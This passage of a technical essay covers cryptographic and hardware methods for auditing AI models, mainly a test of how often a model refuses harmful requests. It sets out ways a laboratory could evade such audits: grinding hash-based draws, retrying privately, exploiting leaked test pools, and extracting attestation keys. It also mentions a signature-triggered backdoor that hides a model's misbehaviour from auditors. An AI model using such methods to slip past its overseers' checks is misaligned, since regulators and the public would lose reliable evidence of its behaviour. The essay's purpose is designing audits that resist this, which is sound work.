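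The new requirement is relaxed knowledge soundness. Roughly, a company can pass only if it knows a model that matches its commitment and has a slightly weaker version of the property. The weaker version is necessary because no finite sample can distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 5.001%. Formally, for every efficient cheating company there must be an efficient program, the extractor, that can recover the committed model from it. If the auditor accepts with probability p, the extractor must recover a model with the weaker property with probability at least

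p − κ,

where κ is a small permitted error. The extractor may also succeed by finding two different models behind the same commitment, but binding makes this practically impossible.

A protocol that meets the definition has three steps:

1. The company commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n test items at random, independently of one another, from the kind of data that matters, and sends them to the company.
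3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on those items.

This order makes the test data independent of the model and its training data, which is the key requirement. Any commitment scheme and proof system with the standard security properties works. The total error κ is the proof system's own error plus the probability that a bad model passes because the test items drawn happen to favor it. A company might also try to keep several models behind one commitment and use whichever performs best on the items drawn. To rule this out, the security argument runs the extractor a second time on new test items. The extractor must then recover either the same model or a different one, which would break the commitment's binding property.

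### What 1,000 fresh requests can show

For an accuracy audit, let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a safety margin. The auditor accepts if the measured error is at most t + δ. A model whose true error is at most t then passes, and a model that passes has a true error of at most t + 2δ. Luck and colleagues show that each of these guarantees fails with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

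With 10,000 items and a margin of two percentage points, this is below one in a thousand. Halving the margin takes 40,000 items.

In the refusal test, an answer counts as an error if the detector doesn't mark it as a refusal, and the laboratory passes if at most 5% of answers are errors. With 1,000 requests, the bound falls to one in a thousand at a margin of about 6.2 points, so a pass shows a true refusal rate of at least 88.8% on requests of this kind. An exact calculation for this test gives a tighter bound.

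| True refusal rate | Chance of at least 950 refusals in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 92.5% | 0.1% |
| 94% | 10% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 96% | 95% |
| 96.8% | 99.9% |

Chance in which requests are sampled is a far larger source of error than the proof, at one in a thousand compared with 2⁻¹⁰³ per round for Sable. An auditor who wants more certainty would therefore gain much more from extra requests than from a stronger proof system. But extra requests take a lot of computing time. At Sable's speed, one graphics processor would need about eleven days to prove 10,000 long answers.

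A random sample can also easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 requests will miss it about 99% of the time. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* describes a more extreme case, in which a service behaves normally unless an input contains a digital signature made with a secret key. An auditor without the key could not find such an input, however many fresh tests they ran.

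*zkLLMPoT* applies the same order of commitment, draw and proof to language models. The auditor first fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores, so that no one can later pick whichever refusal detector gives the result they want. The company then commits to its weights, and the auditor reveals the test text only after that. The proof covers the finished model's score, not the training steps, so the work needed to produce it does not depend on how long training took. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second.

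The paper assumes that the auditor follows the procedure and reports the verdict honestly. If the auditor sent the company the text before the commitment, the proof would look the same. An outsider who doesn't trust the auditor therefore needs public evidence that the text was drawn after the commitment.

### Draws that the laboratory can repeat

If a hash of the laboratory's commitment selects the requests, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, the laboratory can influence the selection. It can change the random string in a hiding commitment, and so get a new set of requests, without changing the model. If it knows the list from which the hash selects, it can run the model on the whole list once and then try new strings until the hash selects an easy set. For a model with a true refusal rate of 92.5%, this would take only about a thousand attempts.

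Allowing for private attempts would add much more work here than in a proof that checks random samples. By the bound above, keeping the same margin against 2⁶⁴ attempts would take about 6,800 requests instead of 1,000. Taking the randomness from an outside source after the laboratory has committed requires much less work.

*Verifiable Random Sampling* explains why some outside sources of randomness can still be manipulated. A verifiable random function is a keyed function whose outputs look random, and the key holder can prove that each output is correct. The key fixes all outputs in advance, so a key holder who colludes with the person choosing the input can predict the result. Even if the key holder is honest, someone who can influence the input may be able to try many inputs and submit the one whose output they prefer.

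The paper's rule is to use the first draw available after a time the verifier has specified, so that a user cannot start several draws and present only the best. A regulator could do the same by naming one future beacon value.

### Choosing the training seed

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Software generates these numbers from a short number called the seed. Many proofs of training show that the declared algorithm, run on committed data with a particular seed, produced the model. If the company picks the seed, it can privately train models with many different seeds and give a proof only for the one it likes best.

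Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, measured how much a company could gain from this. They trained logistic regression models, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with 1,000 seeds and otherwise identical settings. They counted a prediction as confident if the probability was below 45% or above 55%. On the worst of five datasets, 13.5% of the confident predictions flipped under at least one seed, compared with 1.5% on the best.

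No single seed flipped all of these predictions. But a bank that wanted to reject a particular applicant might well find a seed that produced a rejection, and could then give a valid proof that it had trained the model correctly.

| Who picks the seed | How someone could still cheat | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It trains many models and proves its favourite | The company |
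| The auditor | It tells the company the seed early, or lets the company pick | The auditor |
| A public beacon | The company abandons a run and starts again with slightly different data or settings | The beacon and a complete record of training runs |

A public seed works only if the company has already committed to the data, the algorithm and all the settings. Restarting training takes seconds for logistic regression but a great deal of computation for a large language model, so a public seed probably protects large models better. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which deals with proofs that a company has removed data from a model, proposes using a verifiable random function to select the small batches of training examples. This would stop the company from picking favourable batches directly, but the company could still search for them if it controlled the function's key and inputs.

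### Proving closeness to the best model

Tan and colleagues use a proof that does not depend on the seed. Training is meant to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training data. For some kinds of model, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and good training ends near that point whatever the seed. The company can therefore prove that its model is close to the lowest point without proving how it was trained.

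Nobody needs to know where the lowest point is, because the slope of the loss limits how far away it can be. If the bowl has a curvature of at least m everywhere, then

distance from the best model ≤ size of the slope / m.

For example, suppose the loss for a single weight w is (w − 3)². Its slope is 2(w − 3) and its curvature is 2. At w = 3.01 the slope is 0.02, so the best weight is at most 0.01 away. In real problems m is usually unknown, but companies commonly add a penalty for large weights to the loss. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² guarantees that m is at least λ.

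If a logistic regression model is within ε of the best one, each predicted probability differs from the best model's by at most 0.25 × ‖x‖ × ε, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. When Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 models within a distance of 0.01, none flipped a confident prediction. Their proofs took from 13 minutes to about five hours. They had to prove a computation up to 246 times smaller than 1,000 passes of training.

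*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* uses a similar idea to certify that a model protects the privacy of people in its training data. Certification took about three hours for a standard dataset of handwritten digits, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that checked the training steps. The privacy guarantee requires random noise in the model, so the method still needs randomness that the company cannot control.

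Neither method works for a whole neural network, because its loss has many low points and no single best model to measure against. A company could use them for the last layer at most. Both methods also take the training data as given, so a company that chooses the data also determines which model has the lowest loss. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the company cannot make up or replace the training data, and notes that earlier proofs of training assume the same. Each person in a dataset could sign their own record, a possible remedy that Luck and colleagues leave to future work. Until something like this is practical, an auditor will probably learn more about a language model's behaviour from fresh tests than from a proof of training.

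### A published test or a secret one

An audit that anyone can check has to reveal its test requests, because otherwise readers could not tell what the model had refused. Once the requests are public, every laboratory can train on them. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test data or reuse data the company has already seen most of.

A designated-verifier proof hides the test requests from the public but not from the laboratory, which has to run its model on them. After one audit, the test set is no longer useful for testing that laboratory's next model, and it remains useful for testing other laboratories' models only if the first laboratory keeps it secret. The public has to trust whoever holds the set not to leak it or fill it with easy requests.

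Luck and colleagues suggest three ways around this problem, including gathering fresh data for each audit and using secure multiparty computation. Multiparty computation would let the laboratory and the auditor run the model together without the laboratory seeing the requests or the auditor seeing the weights. But it would add a great deal of computation to a proof that already requires a lot, so it is probably impractical for 1,000 answers from a large model.

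Auditors can also keep checking the model on real customers' requests. OATH, one of the nine systems in the survey, does this but assumes that the company, its customers and the auditor do not collude. A laboratory could break this assumption by posing as thousands of customers. Checks on customers' requests also come too late for a regulator deciding whether a laboratory may release a model.

### The refusal test with a sealed pool

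Fresh requests can stay secret until the laboratory commits to its model, then become public. Suppose five organisations each write 10,000 harmful requests and publish a separate hiding commitment to each request. The regulator announces the detector, the pass mark of 950, and which beacon value will decide the draw.

On 1 March the laboratory records the commitment to its weights in a public log. At noon on 2 March the beacon releases the chosen value. Anyone can hash this value to find which 200 requests from each organisation the audit will use. The organisations then open those 1,000 commitments, and anyone can confirm that the requests were in the pool before the draw. A second hash of the same value sets the random seeds for the model's answers, so the laboratory cannot choose the seeds either.

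The laboratory runs the model and publishes a proof that the model refused at least 950 of the 1,000 requests. The proof needs separate, later challenges. The organisations then retire the 1,000 requests and keep the other 49,000 sealed, which is enough for 49 more audits of the same size.

The laboratory might run the model privately, find only 940 refusals, and blame a technical fault for the missing proof. It could then adjust the weights slightly and ask for another draw. A model with a true refusal rate of 94% has about a 10% chance of passing a single draw, but a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten. The regulator should therefore count a missing proof as a failure and publish the number of attempts alongside any pass.

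Some requests may be too dangerous to publish, for example if they contain technical details about weapons. The regulator would have to test the model on these in private, and the public would have to rely on its report.

### Who must still be trusted to build the pool

The beacon makes the draw from the pool fair, but it cannot show that the pool was secret or of good quality. If someone leaked all 50,000 requests before 1 March, the laboratory could train its model to refuse every one, including whichever ones were later drawn.

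A partial leak helps the laboratory less. If it had half the pool, a model that refused all the leaked requests and 90% of the others would average 95% and pass about half the time. If only one of the five organisations leaked its requests, the model would have to refuse 93.75% of the others to reach the same average. It would then refuse all 200 requests from the leaking organisation but only about 187 or 188 from each of the others. The laboratory should therefore prove a separate count for each organisation, so the public can look for such differences.

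The organisations also decide what the test measures. One that favours the laboratory could write requests that any model would refuse, while a hostile one could include harmless questions that a good model should answer. The public can inspect the 1,000 opened requests, which are representative of the rest because they were drawn at random. If a panel removes unsuitable requests, it should do so before anyone outside the laboratory learns the model's answers, because otherwise it could remove requests that the model had failed.

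An organisation might also refuse to open some of its commitments. If the rules allowed it to replace individual requests, it could drop the hardest ones. If they instead required all 200 of its requests to be discarded, it would have much less room to influence the result, but the regulator would need a pass mark for 800 requests.

Even an honestly run pool of requests goes out of date, because laboratories will train on the retired ones. Their models may get better at refusing requests written in that style than at refusing what real users ask. Tests on the sealed requests would then overstate how well the models refuse in real use, even if nobody had leaked the requests. The organisations would need to keep adding requests from new authors and in new styles, and the public would have to trust them to choose well.

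## Which form suits an audit that a regulator and the public must both trust

The public has to trust more people than those who write the test requests, because audit laws determine who may examine a model and how much of the evidence everyone else will see.

### What the law lets auditors and the public see

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.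 The auditor may see whatever the audit reasonably requires, but the company can require the auditor to read confidential material on company premises, and it can forbid copies and restrict notes.

The audit checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework and makes the disclosures the act requires. A proof of 950 refusals would be at most one piece of evidence, for example if the company had promised such a test in its framework. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests. The public therefore relies on the auditor's signature, much as it would after a designated-verifier proof.

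The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, and for general-purpose models. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, as of April 2026, a notified body can examine the test data, ask the provider for further evidence and run its own tests. It can see the model's parameters only if all other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* puts a similar limit on national authorities that want to see source code.

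The Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate these models or appoint independent experts to do so, and providers that refuse access face fines (European Commission, *Article 92*). This power took effect on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the weights, the source code, and any access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, so the provider need not learn the test requests. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets and source code (*Article 78 Confidentiality*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

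None of these provisions mentions cryptographic proofs, but a notified body could accept one as further evidence, and a provider could argue that a sound proof makes access to its parameters unnecessary. The certificate a notified body issues must contain the data needed to identify the system, and a commitment to the weights would identify the model exactly. But a regulator that has the weights can rerun the test itself, so for general-purpose models in the EU, proofs would help the public more than they would help the Commission.

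### Audit designs that researchers have published

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) chose publicly verifiable proofs so that users could check a company's benchmark claims without trusting the company. The company runs its private model on a dataset and publishes the results, the proofs and a hash of the weights.

The paper describes three ways to package the proofs. In the first, the company publishes a separate proof for each output, so anyone can calculate other measures from the same data. A reader could discover, for example, that a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does much worse on some groups of people. For a small model that reads handwritten digits, the whole bundle takes less than 100 megabytes. But a competitor could use the published outputs to train a copy of the model. The other two ways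 combine everything into one proof, which either still shows all the outputs or reveals only the final score. In the refusal test, a proof of the score alone would keep the answers private, but outsiders could not then check whether the detector had judged them sensibly.

South and colleagues demonstrated this on small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that deals more with how a company would fit proofs into its ordinary work. In its example, a bank proves to an auditing firm that a credit score came from the approved model. The framework uses non-interactive proofs because the auditor is offline while the bank makes the proof and may want to check it again months later from a stored file.

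The framework requires the bank's engineers to write down which properties the chosen proof system lacks and why that is acceptable. Its example uses KZG commitments, which a large quantum computer could break. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this because they expect the proof to matter for only 5 to 10 years, but a public archive may have to last much longer.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested *ZK-SR117*, a design for US bank supervision, on real mortgage applications from 2022. The audited model was a logistic regression with four inputs, including income and loan amount. The main measure was the difference between the model's approval rates for white and non-white applicants. They divided 32,768 applications into 32 groups, because a single sum over so many rows overflowed, and made a separate proof for each group. Each proof took less than 4 seconds, so the whole set took about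 two minutes. The proved difference was within 0.0029 of its value on the full held-out data. Proving a second measure, how well the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, took about eight minutes. We can infer little from such a small model about how much computation the same audit of a language model would need.

Uddin and colleagues prefer an offline proof that anyone can check to methods that need the bank and the examiner online together at every examination. Their threat model also supports this choice. They write that the most common real failure of model oversight in US banking is arguably that a supposedly independent validator approves a model without examining it properly. With a public proof, nobody has to take the validator's word for the numbers. The proof cannot show that the person who signed a review thought hard about it, and they do not claim that it can.

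Uddin and colleagues also consider a supervisor who secretly favours a bank. In the full design, a public beacon determines which applications the audit uses, but a supervisor who could choose the date might wait for a beacon value that gives an easy sample. They would therefore publish the dates of all examinations in advance. The design may still have a weakness, because the seed for the sample is the supervisor's signature on the beacon value, and some signature schemes allow many valid signatures on the same message. With such a scheme, a corrupt supervisor could keep signing until the seed gave a favourable sample, so the design needs a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

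Much of this is still a plan. The experiments used a fixed, published seed instead of a beacon, and the prototype has no separate commitment to the weights. Uddin and colleagues translate nine supervisory requirements into statements for a proof, but they tested only two measures from that list end to end, along with a rule for cleaning the data.

Confidential-PROFITT and OATH, two systems for proving fairness, address their proofs to an auditor. An auditor who is taking part anyway loses little by staying online. In the privacy proofs of *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, a simulated local network added 3.4% to the verification time and a long-distance connection added 24%.

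### Hardware attestation as a rival

Trusted hardware is a much faster way to show which model ran. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The chip hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes a system for an agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. For each proposal, a protected program produces a signed record containing hashes of the original document and the cleaned-up text, the identity of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the scores. An auditor checks the signature, compares the software's hash with an approved version, and confirms that the record includes a random value the auditor has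 just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old record. The record doesn't show that the scores were fair or scientifically correct, as Bicakci stresses, and a cryptographic proof wouldn't show that either.

For the refusal test, the protected program would contain the model and the detector and would sign the number of refusals. It could run the ordinary floating-point model at close to normal speed. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite slowdowns of 1.05 to 2.13 times for older image classifiers, while Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model itself. An auditor could also encrypt the test requests, and the program would decrypt them inside the chip. The laboratory would never see the requests, so the auditor could reuse them. Hiding them with cryptography alone would take far more computation.

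Bicakci judged in April 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs were impractical for models with tens of billions of weights. Sable and FlashProve have since made them practical for audits of a limited size, but checking everyday answers still takes far less computation with attestation.

An attestation is publicly verifiable in the sense that anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check it. But the laboratory normally controls the machine. If its engineers extracted the signing key from even one chip, they could sign any number of refusals, and the record would look genuine. Uddin and colleagues mention two earlier attacks on Intel's SGX hardware, Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the machine in its own building, but the laboratory would then have to bring its encrypted weights there and rely on the chip to protect them from the regulator.

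Uddin and colleagues regard the choice between the two methods as a policy decision. A regulator could also require both for the most important results. A laboratory that wanted to fake the count would then have to defeat the chip's protection and break the proof system.

### The case for each form

The main reason to use a designated-verifier proof is that a laboratory will probably show more to a regulator that can't use its records to convince anyone else. A live run also prevents the laboratory from retrying in private, and it leaves no permanent public file.

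A publicly verifiable proof benefits the parties to the audit: the auditor, the laboratory and the regulator. It makes bribing the auditor to misreport the count pointless, and an honest auditor or laboratory can point to it to answer a false accusation. The regulator's later staff can also recheck the result after the original staff have left.

Which case is stronger depends on whether leaks or collusion are the greater danger. When a company uses a safety claim to win customers or to get permission to release a model, I expect collusion to be the greater danger, because the company wants the result to spread.

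### Four kinds of user

A regulator inspecting a model in confidence usually wants details, such as which dangerous requests the model answered. It can rerun the test if it can obtain the weights. A live proof suits it well if it can't obtain them or doesn't want to have to protect them from theft.

But the regulator may later have to defend its decision. Under the Commission's 2026 rules, a provider that faces a fine can see the documents cited in the preliminary findings and gets at least 21 days to respond. A proof that the regulator could have forged would be weak evidence if the provider denied having made it. A public-coin run with signed messages would be stronger evidence, and a court would have little reason to suspect collusion because the regulator and the provider would by then be opponents.

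For a public certificate, the publicly verifiable form is clearly better. Few people will run the checking software themselves, and most will rely on a newspaper, a university or a rival company that has. If one of these checkers lies about the result, any other can expose it by running the same check. With a designated-verifier proof, an outsider who doubts the auditor's verdict cannot test it, because only the auditor can run the check.

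A publicly verifiable proof is also more convenient for a customer who wants to check a single answer. A designated-verifier proof based on VOLE would require a key setup with every customer and a lot of arithmetic on each customer's computer, whereas a FlashProve proof takes only seconds to check. A customer who catches the provider using the wrong model also needs evidence to show a regulator or a court.

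South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and prove the answer later if the customer challenges it. Either side could pay for the proof. The proof confirms only the challenged answer, so it cannot replace random checks across all customers. A customer who forwards the proof must also reveal the prompt and the answer, unless the statement being proved contains only commitments to them.

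States that distrust one another have the hardest problem, because each may suspect the other's auditors, beacons and chips. Suppose two governments agree that neither will deploy a model that fails a certain test. Each could prove its results to the other's inspectors in private runs. The inspectors would draw their own challenges, so they would not have to trust anyone on the other side. This is simple with only two parties, and it keeps the results from everyone else.

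A designated-verifier proof works less well if one government accuses the other of cheating, because allies and neutral countries could not tell from a private transcript who was lying. To produce evidence that other countries will accept, each country could run its own randomness beacon, and the proof could take its challenges from the beacons' combined output. Each country then has to trust only its own beacon, provided that every country commits to its bits in advance. The proof system should also avoid a trusted setup, unless every country takes part in the setup.

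Hardware attestation is a poor choice between such states, because a government might order a chip manufacturer in its territory to sign false records. Neither form of proof about a declared model can show that a country has no undeclared models.

### When one public proof costs less than many private ones

Suppose a public proof costs P to make, a private proof costs D for each verifier, and n verifiers want to check the claim. The private proofs cost nD in total, so the public proof is cheaper when

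n > P/D.

Sable's public proof for 1,000 long answers would take 26 hours of computing. If a designated-verifier proof took 2 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ratio would be 13, and the public proof would take less computing in total from the fourteenth verifier on. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare public proofs with trusted hardware and several other methods, but not with a designated-verifier proof of the same task.

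Some figures given earlier allow a comparison on the same computation. Li and Zhang measured two public proof systems before and after adding the clause that lets the verifier forge proofs. For the VOLE methods, the amount of data can be calculated from the number of field elements the prover sends per multiplication.

| Comparison | One public proof | One private proof | Public proof is cheaper from |
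|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16, about a million equations | 22.9 s | 24.9 s | The first verifier |
| Aurora, same computation | 552 s | 1,003 s | The first verifier |
| VOLE methods, data sent for a billion multiplications | 24 GB | 8 GB | The fourth verifier |
| Refusal test, illustrative | 26 hours | 2 hours | The fourteenth verifier |

Li and Zhang's method adds a clause to a public proof, which can only make the proof larger, so a laboratory would choose it for deniability, not speed. The VOLE methods can save money, but only when there are few verifiers. If Weng's 2024 figures still held, private proofs would be 10 to 1,000 times faster to make than public ones, and one public proof would take less time than a separate private proof for each verifier once there were somewhere between 11 and 1,001 verifiers. For large language models, the speed advantage of private proofs is probably much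 smaller now.

Checking also costs something. If each verifier spends u to check the public proof and w to check a private one, the condition becomes

n > P/(D + w − u).

Suppose a public proof costs $100 to make and $1 to check, while a private one costs $6 to make for each verifier and $5 to check. The public proof is then cheaper overall if there are at least eleven verifiers. If checking were free, it would take seventeen. If checking a public proof cost more than making and checking a private one, the public proof would never be cheaper.

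A laboratory often doesn't know how many verifiers will come forward. It can make private proofs until they have taken as much time in total as a public proof would, then make the public proof if another verifier asks. In the example where a public proof takes 26 hours and a private one takes 2, it would make up to 13 private proofs before switching. Its total proving time would never be more than twice what it would have been had it known the number of verifiers in advance. To be able to switch, the laboratory has to keep the exact weights and test data, since a later proof must refer to the same commitment.

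These formulas include only people who check a proof themselves. A public audit may have millions of readers but only five checkers, and designated-verifier proofs for those five could well take less computation than a publicly verifiable proof. The readers would then have to trust the five, so a regulator should not choose the form of proof based on computation alone.

### Combining a confidential audit with a public proof

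An audit can use both forms if every part refers to the same commitment. For the refusal test, it might go as follows.

1. The laboratory publishes a hiding commitment to its weights in a dated public log.
2. The regulator publishes the detector, the pass mark, the beacon value that will select the requests, and a list of the results that will become public.
3. After the draw, the laboratory and the regulator hold a confidential live audit. The regulator sees individual answers, results for each type of danger, and results on requests that are too dangerous to publish.
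4. The laboratory publishes a proof, which anyone can check, that the committed model refused at least 950 of the 1,000 public requests.
5. The regulator signs a statement that its confidential audit used the same commitment.

The log lets everyone confirm that the confidential audit and the public proof concern the same model.

The list in the second step prevents the laboratory and the regulator from looking at all the results and publishing only the most flattering one, whose proof would still be valid. A model with an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The regulator should therefore name the public test before anyone knows the results, and treat a missing proof as a failure.

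The public cannot check the confidential audit, so if the regulator announces that the model also refused every dangerous request, readers have to trust the regulator. The laboratory could support the announcement with a second public proof, containing a commitment to the secret requests instead of the requests themselves. Readers would then know that the count was correct, but not whether the requests were dangerous.

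The public proof in the fourth step should reveal only whether the model passed, which South and colleagues' third kind of package makes possible. Uddin and colleagues point out that each such result reveals at most one bit about the model. Ten results every quarter would reveal at most 40 bits a year, far too few to reconstruct a model's weights.

If the laboratory will not agree to immediate publication, it can make the publicly verifiable proof during the audit and leave it with the regulator under seal. The sealed proof should state the exact count, whether good or bad, and the laboratory should publish a hash of the proof the same day. A court could later order the proof's release, and the hash would show that nobody had replaced it. Until then, the public has only the regulator's word. An official could also leak the sealed proof, which would convince everyone who saw it, so the laboratory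 loses the protection a deniable proof would give.

None of this shows which model the laboratory serves to customers after the audit. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with hardware attestation or with signed logs of what the company runs. A laboratory could use a cryptographic proof for the audit, which happens once per model, and attestation for everyday answers, because proving each one would take too much computation. Customers who didn't trust the attestation hardware could still ask for proofs of occasional answers.

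The table lists who could deceive the public under each arrangement. It leaves out people who can break the cryptography or exploit a software fault. It also leaves out leaked test requests, which could help a laboratory under every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who could deceive the public | Whose help they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit and a signed certificate | The auditor, by certifying a false count | Nobody's |
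| | The laboratory, by having a false count certified | The auditor's |
| Five separate private audits, of which three must agree | The laboratory | Three auditors' |
| Attested run on trusted hardware | The laboratory, by signing a false count | The chip manufacturer's, or nobody's if it can extract a key |
| Confidential audit and a public proof of the summary | The regulator, about the confidential results only | Nobody's |
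| | The laboratory, about the confidential results only | The regulator's |
| Confidential audit and a sealed public proof | The regulator, by misreporting the result until the proof comes out | Nobody's, if the laboratory stays silent |
| Public proof of the audit, attestation of later answers | The laboratory, about which model it serves | The chip manufacturer's, or nobody's if it can extract a key |

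The public proof of the summary prevents anyone from faking the published count, and the regulator still gets its confidential details. This arrangement therefore seems the best choice for an audit that both the regulator and the public must trust. It takes more work than either form alone, because the laboratory has to prove some of the same computation twice. A regulator that holds the weights can rerun the model for its confidential audit instead of relying on a second proof.

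A laboratory could adopt much of this under the Illinois act without waiting for a new law. The auditor already has to describe the method and the information reviewed, and the company has to publish the report, with redactions. The report could give the commitment to the audited model and the hash of a public proof. Readers could then check the refusal count themselves, and would need to trust the auditor only for what no proof covers, such as whether the company's managers follow the safety framework.
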